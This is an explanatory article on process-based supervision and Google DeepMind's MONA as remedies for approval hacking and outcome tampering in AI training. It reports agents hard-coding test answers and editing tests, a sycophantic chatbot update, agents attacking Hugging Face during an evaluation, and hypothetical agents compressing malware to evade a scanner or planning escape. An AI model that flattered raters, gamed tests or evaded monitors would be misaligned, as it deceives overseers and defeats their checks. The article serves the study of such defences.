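# Process-based supervision as a remedy for approval hacking and outcome tampering

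## What are approval hacking and outcome tampering, and what is the proposed remedy?

Process-based supervision trains AI systems by rewarding each step of a task for how it looks to an overseer, instead of rewarding the final result or the overall impression the work makes. The overseer may be a person, another AI model or both. Researchers have proposed the method as a remedy for two failures of training by reward: approval hacking, in which an AI system learns to impress its judge without doing better work, and outcome tampering, in which it learns to produce good measurements without achieving what the measurements should show.

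### How reward shapes behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a person or program returns a numerical score (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system's policy is its current probability of taking each available action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers train ChatGPT by giving the model a prompt, having it write responses, rating them with a mixture of reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

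Many tasks take several steps, each ending when the system receives a reward or a response from its environment. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier steps with the rewards that follow them, so an action that earns no reward itself will become more frequent if it tends to lead to a large reward later.

This procedure makes no reference to what the designers intended. Suppose that 20 of a chatbot's 100 sample replies flatter the user, and that 10 of the 25 best-rated replies are flattering. Flattery then makes up 20% of all replies but 40% of the best-rated ones, so an update that favours the best-rated replies will make the chatbot flatter more. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves the general case for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences between responses. It shows that sycophancy, the tendency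 to affirm a user's stance even against the facts, increases when sycophantic replies make up a disproportionate share of the high-reward replies that the model already gives before this training.

Let V(x, y) be the true value to the developers of response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) the reward they can compute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the mismatch between them, the "proxy gap", as V(x, y) − R(x, y), and uses "reward hacking" for cases where training shifts the policy towards responses that score high on R while V gets worse. Early in training, R and V tend to rise together, since good answers usually score well. Harder optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs unlike those the evaluator was trained on, where a high score may no longer indicate a good response. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, by which a measure that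 becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.

### Impressing the judge

Approval hacking is behaviour that makes an evaluator rate the work more highly without making the work better. A builder who paints over a damp wall just before the client's inspection is approval hacking. So is a chatbot that praises a poor business plan because it has learned that its raters like agreement.

OpenAI released a model with this fault in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed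 to like it, as one would expect if the update had made it better at winning approval. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway and began a full rollback within days. This account relies on OpenAI's own early assessment, and the update included several changes, so the case does not isolate the effect of the buttons.

Human ratings do not always favour flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines three collections of human preference judgements with a grader that accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. It is also unsettled whether sycophancy starts with feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026)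 notes that Perez and colleagues found sycophancy in 2023 in models without such training, but that nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous researcher, could not reproduce the finding on OpenAI's base models. The case for concern rests only on the narrower claim that training will amplify sycophancy where the scores favour agreement over accuracy.

### Tampering with the result

Outcome tampering is changing a measured result, or the measurement itself, without achieving what the result is meant to show. If a call centre pays its staff by average call length, an employee can hang up on difficult callers, which changes the result, or edit the call log, which changes the measurement. Coding agents, which are AI models that write and run software over many steps, are often rewarded based on whether a program passes automated tests. An agent can change the result by hard-coding the answers, which means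 writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs from a list. It can also change the measurement by weakening or deleting the tests.

To find out how often this happens, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and let them read and edit the test files. Tampering was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers once and Anthropic's Claude Code three times, while Google's Gemini CLI altered the testing script once, although its submitted program was correct. The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Nine problems is a small sample, and the agents ran on models from 2025, but it makes sense that tampering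 was more common with faulty tests, because cheating is most tempting when honest work cannot earn the reward.

Tampering also occurs during training. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, had an automated reviewer examine a model's attempts at software repair tasks. The reviewer found tampering with the expected test results in 3.7% of attempts and with the surrounding evaluation code in 8.3%. These attempts passed 47% and 41% of the time, compared with 60% for the model's attempts overall, perhaps because the model resorted to tampering on tasks it was already failing. The model found a copy of the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. The team had already closed some of the easier loopholes, so the figures describe a fairly well-defended training environment.

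Larger tasks seem to leave more room for agents to game their tests. *SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks that range up to operating system kernels. The 90th percentile of the gap between the two scores grew by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Some of that gap may be honest error, since a forgotten requirement and a shortcut affect the scores in the same way.

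In the most serious recent case, which went far beyond test files, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to do so mainly to find out how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

### Why curing one failure invites the other

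Measuring results avoids relying on the opinion of a gullible judge, but results are open to tampering, and a measure is usually narrower than the goal. A checker that looks only at the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning, yet developers often assume that rewards from automatic checkers are robust, as Wang and colleagues point out. A milder remedy keeps the human judge and shows them what an answer leads to. Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this with simulated consequences to counter sycophancy. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that feedback given in hindsight gives an agent an incentive to arrange consequences that look good, because its reward depends on them.

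When agents tamper with the tests, the natural response is to have a judge read the work. The Qwen Team added a model to screen out badly specified tasks and a monitor to watch the agent's conduct. Across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the rate of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the rate of clean solutions rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. But an agent can learn to impress a judge, which brings back the problem of approval hacking. *The Verification Horizon* compares tests, model judges and human experts. Tests are easy to run at scale and hard to fool, but they measure only a small part of what people want. Model judges are also easy to run at scale and capture more of what people want, but a model that keeps improving against them can eventually fool them. Human experts capture what people want and are hard to fool, but they cannot review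 work at the scale of training.

Gabor and colleagues found that model judges detected misbehaviour very well. On the problems whose tests were sound, GPT-5 missed no case of misbehaviour and raised one false alarm. However, the sample contained only 12 cases, and the agents had not been trained against these judges. A judge that detects misbehaviour very well can still be a poor source of reward, because training pushes agents towards whatever the judge overlooks.

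### The proposed remedy

The claim under examination is that rewarding legible steps, which an overseer endorses in advance, avoids both approval hacking and outcome tampering.

In process-based supervision, the overseer estimates how useful a step will be without observing its results, which is called foresight approval. Since the reward does not depend on later results, the agent has nothing to gain by tampering with them. If a coding agent has to write its own tests, for example, the overseer rates how good the tests are, and the agent earns no more for them when its program later passes. The hope for approval hacking is more modest. A small, readable step should leave the agent less room to mislead the overseer than a large finished product does.

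The idea predates today's language models. Farquhar and colleagues see a similar target in the "approval-directed agents" that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in 2014. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after long consideration, then takes the one with the highest expected rating rather than the one it expects to lead to the best outcome. Christiano thought mistakes would tend to be mild, because an overseer who rated carelessly would get a half-hearted agent rather than a hostile one. He also accepted that performance would be limited, since an action has to look good to the overseer as well as to the agent.

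In 2022 the research organisation Ought turned the idea into a general programme, and credited it mainly to Christiano and the researcher Jon Uesato. It placed machine learning systems on a spectrum from process-based, where people break a task into parts they understand and supervise the reasoning steps directly, to outcome-based, where developers optimise the whole system for final results. Ought's example of trust in a process was the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed. Likewise, an AI business adviser could learn from returns and come to favour decisions that look good in hindsight, or it could imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor with tools for checking them thoroughly.

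Ought called process supervision "safety by construction", arguing that a model can't game an outcome measure if there isn't one. In the same essay, it conceded that end-to-end training could almost always do better on any single metric, and that outcome-based approaches had mostly prevailed in the history of machine learning. Uesato and colleagues experimented with step-level feedback in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues did so in 2023, though methods called process supervision differ in whether the feedback on a step may take results into account.

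MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Google DeepMind published in January 2025, is the version with the most explicit argument about incentives. "Non-myopic approval" is the paper's term for foresight approval. Myopic optimisation means that training reinforces each step using only that step's own reward, not later rewards. In a podcast interview with the co-author David Lindner, the host Filan (2025) described the training target as "a human's sense of whether those actions are generally good". Any long-term planning the agent learns therefore has to come from the overseer's foresight.

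Farquhar and colleagues do not claim that MONA avoids both failures. It is meant for multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two actions to earn a high reward and none would be enough alone. This includes tampering now to collect reward later. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward. Sycophancy is of this kind, since it takes only one flattering reply, and they state that MONA cannot solve it. They also state that an agent under MONA still has an incentive to make a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. They look to other oversight methods for these problems, and those methods would have to make the overseer harder to fool.

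## Which different proposals go by the name "process-based supervision"?

MONA is one of at least four proposals that go by the name "process-based supervision", and the shared name has confused even specialists. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recounts needing a 7,000-word comment thread to find out what another writer meant by it. When Farquhar and colleagues published MONA, it looked to him like the same idea, but their paper used "process supervision" for something else, so he had to ask again. In all four proposals an overseer judges steps, but they differ in what the overseer may know when judging and in how the training uses the judgement.

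### Step labels for mathematical solutions

In research on mathematical reasoning, process-based supervision means marking a written solution step by step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, had a language model write solutions to grade-school word problems. Annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's whole attempt, and marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that a solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The researchers labelled every step before it correct and the rest incorrect, which gave them 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. They used these labels to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. For comparison, they also trained an outcome reward model, which learns from whether the final answers were right.

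The researchers used the process reward model to pick the best of 96 finished solutions and to guide further training. For the training, the language model wrote 96 candidates for each step, the procedure kept the one with the highest score, and the model continued from there until it reached an answer. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the resulting solutions. Because each step was selected on its own score, later scores had no influence on earlier steps, so this training was already myopic in MONA's sense. It still depended partly on results, because the process reward model started as a copy of the outcome reward model, and the researchers chose among five rounds of training by looking at final answers.

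Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected labels at OpenAI on a much larger scale, with 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. To use the labellers' time well, the researchers mostly showed them "convincing" wrong solutions, which had a wrong final answer but a high rating from the current reward model. Outcomes therefore helped decide which solutions people read, but not how they marked them. The researchers scored each solution by the probability that every step was correct, which they calculated by multiplying the step scores. For example, a solution with ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, scores about 60%.

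Lightman and colleagues used these scores only to choose among finished solutions. They deliberately did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions, so their experiments never rewarded it for its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, nonetheless claims that the method "directly rewards the model for following an aligned chain-of-thought" (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer). A developer could use the reward model to train a model this way, but the paper does not report doing so.

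These labels also differ from foresight approval, because a labeller decides whether a step is correct, while MONA's overseer estimates how useful it will be. The two judgements mostly agree for a line of algebra. They can differ for an agent's actions, because a command may run without error and still do nothing for the task, or do harm.

### Systems built from understandable parts

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), by Stuhlmüller and Byun, is about designing whole systems. They see the central problem as reducing a long task to short tasks that each make sense on their own, so that people can demonstrate them or give feedback on them. Their example is a literature review on whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one studied a relevant population, was a randomised trial and had an acceptable risk of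 bias. It then summarises the papers that pass, or relaxes the question and searches again if none do. The designer can fix this breakdown in advance, or the system can work it out as it goes, since breaking up a task is itself a short task that people can supervise.

Developers train each part of the system only on its own task. A question-answering system might have one network that turns questions into web searches, another that picks relevant extracts from the results and a third that summarises them, each learning from human demonstrations of its task or feedback on it. Developers could instead train the search network to improve the ratings of the final answers. WebGPT, a question-answering system, was trained this way, and Ought places it between process and outcome supervision.

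Dividing a system into separate parts doesn't by itself make it process-based. MuZero, a program that reached expert level at Go and chess, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all three together to win more reward, so none of them has to represent anything that a person would recognise. The safety of Ought's design depends on people understanding what each part does, so Ought wants to limit the computation and memory in each part that nobody can inspect. Ought also concedes in its essay that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, because training sets their internal numbers to whatever makes the network as a whole work well.

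### The "shell game" objection

That concession leads to the main objection to the name. Byrnes imagines an AI system asked to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to detect their surroundings. The system thinks, then prints that step 1 is to list the technical approaches and their material costs. It thinks again and prints that step 1.1 is to search every paper and patent on the subject, and so on. People occasionally audit a random printout and use their verdict as a training signal.

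The printouts describe what the system is doing, and together they look like a process, but each one is the outcome of a period of thinking that nobody can see. Byrnes therefore felt that calling this process-based was "almost a shell game". He also complained that the label blurred the developers' plan to audit the printouts with their hope that nothing else important is going on. The system might spend its thinking time working out how to escape, and use the next printout to manipulate whoever reads it.

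How much this matters for Ought's design depends on how much opaque thinking each part does. Byrnes is open to the argument that a language model cannot do enough thinking before printing a single character to form a dangerous plan. But he doubts that a system this limited could do much useful work. If he is right, Ought has to choose between parts too simple to be dangerous and parts capable enough to be worth building.

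### Thinking in isolation, then proposing a step

Byrnes at first assumed that every version of process-based supervision must rely on limiting the hidden thinking. He eventually concluded that the version of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, does not. Karnofsky, who got the idea mainly from Christiano, described it in a 2022 essay on how a company might align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. In Byrnes's reconstruction, training goes as follows:

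1. The AI system thinks in isolation. It can't send data to the internet or talk to people, although it may consult a stored copy of the internet.
2. It proposes a step that it cannot carry out in isolation. This may be a suggestion for people to act on, or an email or computer command that a simple script could send.
3. In a small fraction of cases, the overseers freeze the system before anyone carries out the proposal, and judge how reasonable it looks, perhaps next to alternatives.
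4. They use the verdict to update the system, but only for the work it has done since the previous step. The update treats everything earlier as fixed.
5. In all other cases the script carries out the step, and the system goes back to thinking.

In this version, overseers don't need to see the system's thinking. The system could brainstorm for five hours in a way that no human can follow, then propose a single email, and the scheme would still count as process-based supervision. The hidden thinking cannot affect the outside world while it is under way, and the overseers judge the email before it is sent. Suppose an earlier email had helped the project by tricking a supplier into handing over a password. Ordinary reinforcement learning would make such emails more frequent because they led to success. In Karnofsky's scheme, the project's success has no effect on the training, so the trick is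 reinforced only if an auditor reads the email and likes it.

The reply works, but it covers less than the name suggests. It concerns only which behaviour the training reinforces and gives no assurance about what the system is thinking. Byrnes agrees that the scheme addresses the danger that a system grabs a little money or influence unnoticed, does better at its task as a result, and so learns to grab more. He points out that it does not address a system that behaves well throughout training and turns on its developers later, which he still regards as a massive problem.

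The scheme also depends on isolating the system. Byrnes thought ordinary computer security would stop a system from escaping by accident and learning that escape is rewarded, though he accepted that a system trying to escape would probably be very hard to contain. He wrote this in 2023, and since the attack on Hugging Face, developers can hardly take good isolation for granted.

### Two questions behind one name

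One of MONA's authors confirmed, in reply to Byrnes, that MONA is the same idea as in his post. The details differ a little. In MONA's experiments every step earns a reward, whereas Karnofsky's overseers audit only a few. MONA also lets the environment reward a step for its immediate results, such as the share of tests that a program passes. When deciding whether to approve a step for its longer-term usefulness, the overseer may listen to the agent's own explanation or spend thousands of hours researching the likely consequences, but may not wait to see what happens. Farquhar and colleagues specifically exclude step rewards "reverse-engineered from outcomes".

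In the same online discussion, a commenter asked whether MONA just means using process-based feedback and no outcome-based feedback. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, replied that it also means not passing rewards backwards in time, and called this a "semi-orthogonal axis". The name "process-based supervision" runs two questions together:

- Does the feedback on a step depend on consequences that someone has observed?
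- Do later rewards reinforce earlier steps?

Feedback can look process-based and still depend on consequences. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person evaluating a reasoning step may be judging the step itself or deferring to how it turned out. Their outcome reward model scores every step, but each step's training label is whether the solution reached the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues place Math-Shepherd (2024), a method for labelling steps without human annotators, among the automatic methods that break their rule because the labels depend on outcomes.

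The degree of dependence also varies. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, roughly in order of safety. At the safe end, overseers imagine how they would finish the task themselves and approve a step if it would help them do so. At the other end, they actually play out the rest of the task and use the final reward. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah would relax the rule slightly and let the overseer see the immediate result of each click, because this seems safe and should prevent some silly mistakes.

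When later rewards count, an agent's foresight comes from the training procedure, which can reinforce preparations that nobody understands. Otherwise it comes from the overseer, who has to see the point of those preparations. Shah's "semi" is apt because the two questions are not fully independent. If an overseer plays out the whole task and then repeats the calculation that ordinary reinforcement learning would have made, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again, even though each step formally has only its own reward.

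The table sorts the main training methods by these two questions and gives the failure that each combination leaves open.

| | Later rewards reinforce earlier steps | Only a step's own reward reinforces it |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback depends on observed consequences** | Ordinary outcome training. *Open:* outcome tampering, including tampering that takes many steps to set up. | Step labels derived from outcomes, as in Math-Shepherd, if each step learns only from its own label. *Open:* outcome tampering, because the label already contains the later result. |
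| **Feedback does not depend on observed consequences** | Step rewards inside ordinary reinforcement learning. *Open:* early steps that make later rewards easier to earn, as well as approval hacking within a step. | MONA; RLHF on single replies. *Open:* approval hacking within a step. |

Adding step rewards to ordinary reinforcement learning is the combination most likely to make an agent seem safer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues point out that step rewards encourage an agent to follow a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward. A coding agent that writes its own tests can earn the overseer's approval for tests that are correct but far too easy, then a second reward when its program passes them. Because each step looks acceptable, the bad process is harder to detect than it would be without step rewards. The problem remains even if every reward comes from an overseer's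 judgment, because the agent still benefits from an early step that makes the overseer easier to please later.

Labels derived from outcomes fail for a different reason. Even if the training is perfectly myopic, a step that secretly rigs the final result will get a good label because the final result was good. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this, in which a frozen model finished the task and its score served as the approval for the earlier step, and the agent went back to gaming the reward. The danger is smaller in school mathematics, where a line of working cannot alter the answer key. The main problem there is that faulty reasoning gets credit when it happens to end in the right answer. The danger of tampering is far greater with agents that can change files, sensors or people's behaviour. If a developer uses such labels inside ordinary reinforcement learning, they offer no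 more protection against tampering than outcome training does.

Karnofsky's scheme belongs with MONA in the table, and so does Ought's design in its pure form, in which no part learns from the results of the whole. Uesato and colleagues' step-by-step training comes close, but their annotators could see where each step had led. Lightman and colleagues' experiments don't belong in the table because they trained a grader but not the model that wrote the solutions.

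### How MONA differs from RLHF

Standard RLHF, the method that produced sycophantic chatbots, shares a cell with MONA because a rater judges each reply as it stands, and training credits the reply with its own rating, not with the ratings of later replies in the conversation. A chatbot trained this way has no incentive to spend three turns winning a user's trust to earn a better rating on the fourth. Like an agent under MONA, it can still gain by flattering the rater in the turn being judged.

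RLHF can easily fall outside this cell. If developers train a chatbot on ratings of whole conversations, later approval reinforces earlier replies. If raters see simulated consequences, as Liang and colleagues proposed, their feedback depends on what the reply led to in the simulation. A user's feedback also depends on consequences if they try out a chatbot's advice before pressing the thumbs-up button.

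Unlike standard RLHF, MONA can combine approval with a reward from the environment for the step itself. Developers can also extend its horizon to count rewards from the next few steps, which tends to make the agent more capable but gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking. With the shortest horizon and no reward from the environment, MONA is more or less RLHF for an agent's actions, and with the longest horizon it becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

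The remaining difference is what the overseer has to judge. Someone who rates a chatbot's reply usually judges a finished product, but when a coding agent has just written its tests, its overseer has to estimate how useful those tests will be for checking a program that does not exist yet.

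## Why would approving steps in advance remove the incentive to tamper with outcomes?

An overseer who rates tests for a program that does not exist yet will sometimes misjudge them, and may not notice that a step starts a tampering attempt. MONA's safety argument allows for both mistakes because it depends on which rewards the training procedure counts when it reinforces a step, and on whether tampering can raise any of them.

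### The objectives

Suppose a task has T steps. At step i the agent is in a state sᵢ, which covers everything in the situation that affects what can happen next, and its policy π selects an action aᵢ. The reward for that action in that state is r(sᵢ, aᵢ), or r(i) for short. Farquhar and colleagues compare three objectives, each a quantity that training pushes the policy to maximize at every step.

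In ordinary reinforcement learning, the quantity is the current reward plus the expected later rewards:

r(i) + E[γ r(i+1) + γ² r(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) r(T)]

E is the average over the ways the rest of the task could go, given the agent's policy and any randomness in the environment. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much less a reward counts for each step it is delayed. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its full value.

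Myopic optimisation keeps only the first term:

r(i)

This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0. An agent trained this way can still act coherently over a long task, just as language models that learn to predict one word at a time can write whole paragraphs. But the training does not reinforce early preparatory steps that earn no reward themselves.

MONA supplies that encouragement through the overseer:

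I(i) + A(i)

Here I(i) is the immediate reward from the environment, and A(i) is foresight approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can also merge the two into a single score.

Developers who want more foresight from the training itself can extend the horizon by M steps:

E[I(i) + γ I(i+1) + … + γ^M I(i+M)] + A(i+M+1)

With M set to 2, for example, training counts the immediate rewards for the current step and the next two, then relies on the overseer's approval of the step after those. (With M set to 0, the formula takes approval from the next step instead of the current one, so it does not quite reduce to the basic version.) Discounting gradually reduces the weight of more distant rewards, whereas this version counts nearby rewards almost fully and gives those beyond the horizon no direct weight. Rewards beyond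 the horizon can still have an indirect effect, because they shape how the agent will act at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards inside the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be more benign than optimising for the distant rewards directly, but say the effect is hard to predict.

### What the theorem rules out

To make the safety claim precise, Farquhar and colleagues draw each training method as a causal influence diagram. Arrows run from causes to effects, one node stands for the agent's decision, and "utility nodes" stand for the rewards that the decision is meant to increase. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in a diagram with a single decision, a control incentive over X is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision,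 through X, to a utility node.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Each state affects a reward, and each reward is a utility node, so chains of arrows run from the action through all the later states to their rewards.

Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval for the current step are utility nodes. Later rewards will matter when the agent takes later steps, but no arrow leads from them to either of these nodes. The paper's Theorem 3.1 therefore states that when a MONA agent chooses a step, it has a control incentive over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over later states and rewards too.

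The "current state" in the theorem includes the action's own effects, because the diagram has an arrow from the action to that state. So an agent can still gain if, before the step ends, it tampers with something that affects its score. This is why Farquhar and colleagues want each step to be too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage.

The proof also assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving a score, the diagram must include such an arrow, which creates a path from the action through its consequences to the approval. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only if the developer ensures that approval does not depend on observed consequences.

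The theorem holds even if the overseer does not recognise tampering. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent, trained to make money with a computer, that discovers it can extort money by sending out malicious software. A scanner checks all outgoing code and catches the malware. If the scanner is part of the training signal, ordinary reinforcement learning might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is a good idea, even if the overseer has never thought of using compression to evade the scanner.

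### A worked example

Suppose an agent's job is to reduce complaints about a piece of software, and its later reward is higher when the company's online form records fewer complaints. Its first step can be either to fix a bug that annoys customers or to redesign the form so that many people give up before submitting it. The overseer doesn't notice the problem with the redesign and thinks it is just tidying, slightly less useful than the bug fix, so it gives the bug fix an approval of 0.6 and the redesign 0.5. The bug fix would later earn a reward of 1, and the redesign would earn 2.

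The table shows the total that training would try to increase, assuming no immediate rewards from the environment and no discounting. In the last two rows, the overseer arrives at the approval differently.

| Training | Fix the bug | Redesign the form | Step favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | Redesign |
| MONA | 0.6 | 0.5 | Bug fix |
| MONA, but approval includes the observed later reward | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | Redesign |
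| MONA, but a persuasive explanation raises approval of the redesign | 0.6 | 0.7 | Redesign |

Under ordinary training, the later reward outweighs the overseer's mild preference for the bug fix. Under MONA, that preference determines the choice, and would do so even if the redesign later earned 2,000 instead of 2. Discounting would be a much weaker protection. With the original numbers, ordinary training would favour the bug fix only if γ were below 0.1. With a later reward of 2,000, γ would have to be below about 0.00005.

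When approval includes the observed later reward, the totals are the same as in ordinary training, although each step is still trained only on its own score.

With the persuasive explanation, the agent instead influences the approval itself. The theorem still holds, because nobody has looked at the consequences and the theorem leaves the agent with a control incentive over its approval. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting the agent explain its actions before the overseer scores them can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The overseer could also have preferred the redesign by mistake, without any persuasion. MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't recognize the tampering, but it fails if the overseer prefers the tampering to the honest alternative.

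### Six ways to construct approval

Real overseers have to get their numbers from somewhere. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. *The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves.* The redesigned form would score well only if the overseer could see a use for it in their own plan. This is the most restrictive option, because the overseer has to be able to plan the whole task.
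2. *The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on.* They do not observe what the agent does next. Judging a plan is easier than inventing one, so this allows steps that the overseer would not have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments.
3. *The overseer delegates the prediction.* A research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on the result, may understand steps that the overseer does not. But traders who realise that the redesign will make the complaint count collapse could bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. The overseer would then approve the tampering without understanding it.
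4. *The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, or in reality, and uses the resulting reward.* This protects against any hack that the overseer is very unlikely to complete. It does not protect against a hack that they might complete unwittingly, so the agent gains by setting one up and nudging the overseer towards the next move.
5. *The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer bases approval on the results.* If the simulator is perfect, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If it isn't, the agent at least has no incentive to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
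6. *The overseer replays ordinary reinforcement learning in the real world.* This removes MONA's safety benefit altogether.

The protection fails most clearly when the overseer runs the task instead of predicting how it will go, because the agent can then earn approval by influencing what happens in the run. Protection can weaken earlier, as it does with the prediction market. Although nobody has observed the outcome, the traders have forecast the recorded reward so well that the approval now rewards using the loophole. In the online discussion of MONA, Farquhar and colleagues accepted that it would no longer be accurate to say that individual people understand the agent's strategy if a prediction market were used.

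Another of the paper's theorems illustrates the same problem. It proves that if approval equals the reward a perfect agent could expect to collect after the step, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original task. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as proof that myopic training can, in principle, solve any task. But "optimal" here means collecting the most recorded reward, so if the reward has a loophole, the optimal policy will use it. In the complaints example, perfect forecasts of the later reward would give the bug fix an approval of 1 and the redesign 2. Approval protects against tampering only if the overseer judges whether a step serves the real purpose of the task, rather than just forecasting the score.

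### The precursor: decoupled approval

So far, the training procedure has received the same score that the overseer gave. An agent that can interfere with the channel between the overseer and the training procedure has a simpler way to cheat. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that myopic training on approval does not prevent this kind of tampering. If an action corrupts the channel and its score then arrives through that channel, the action inflates its own score.

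The agent could describe each action to a supervisor, who scores it before the agent carries it out. This would work, but it is impractical to have a person approve every action in real time. Decoupled approval gets a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the policy independently chooses two actions, one to carry out and one "query" action for the supervisor to score. Training uses the score only to make the query action more or less frequent.

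Suppose that tampering with the channel adds 5 to any score that passes through it, and that the supervisor's true approval is 0.6 for the honest action and 0.5 for tampering. If the supervisor scores the action that the agent has just taken, tampering scores 5.5 and training favours it. Now suppose that the scored action is chosen independently of the action taken, and that the agent tampers half the time. Whichever action is scored, there is a one-in-two chance that its score is raised by 5. The average score is 3.1 for the honest action and 3.0 for tampering, so the honest action keeps its lead of 0.1.

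To prove this in general, let δ(k) be the true approval of query k, let c be the corruption, and let g(k) be the direction in which training would adjust the policy to make k more frequent. The average update is E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)]. Because the agent chooses the action and the query independently, this equals E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]. The average of g(k) is zero, since the probabilities of all actions add up to one and training can't make every action more frequent at once. The corruption term is therefore zero, and the average update is the same as it would be with uncorrupted approval.

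The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score for every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about those same actions. If redesigning the form also convinces the supervisor that redesigning forms is a good idea, separating the action from the query will not cancel the effect. Uesato and colleagues also assume that approval is accurate enough that an agent gets the best long-term results by always taking the most approved action.

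MONA's theorem needs neither assumption, because it doesn't cover the agent's influence over its current approval. Accurate approval makes a MONA agent more useful, but the incentive to arrange later rewards disappears even if approval is poor. However, the agent can still gain by corrupting the score for its current step, which is the problem that decoupled approval addresses. The two methods are compatible, and both require the supervisor to score actions that nobody has carried out by imagining their effects.

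Uesato and colleagues tested their method in a simulated 3D room where agents collected apples. The distance between two movable blocks represented the score used for training, so an agent could change its score by pushing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the true score and the observed score ever differed by more than 10. They tested each approval method with two different learning algorithms.

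| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Myopic training on approval | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly how often an agent moves them by accident. Most of the improvement came with the switch from ordinary training to myopic approval, but that switch also replaced the reward with approval from a network trained on secure rewards. That approval was therefore far better than a human supervisor could be expected to provide.

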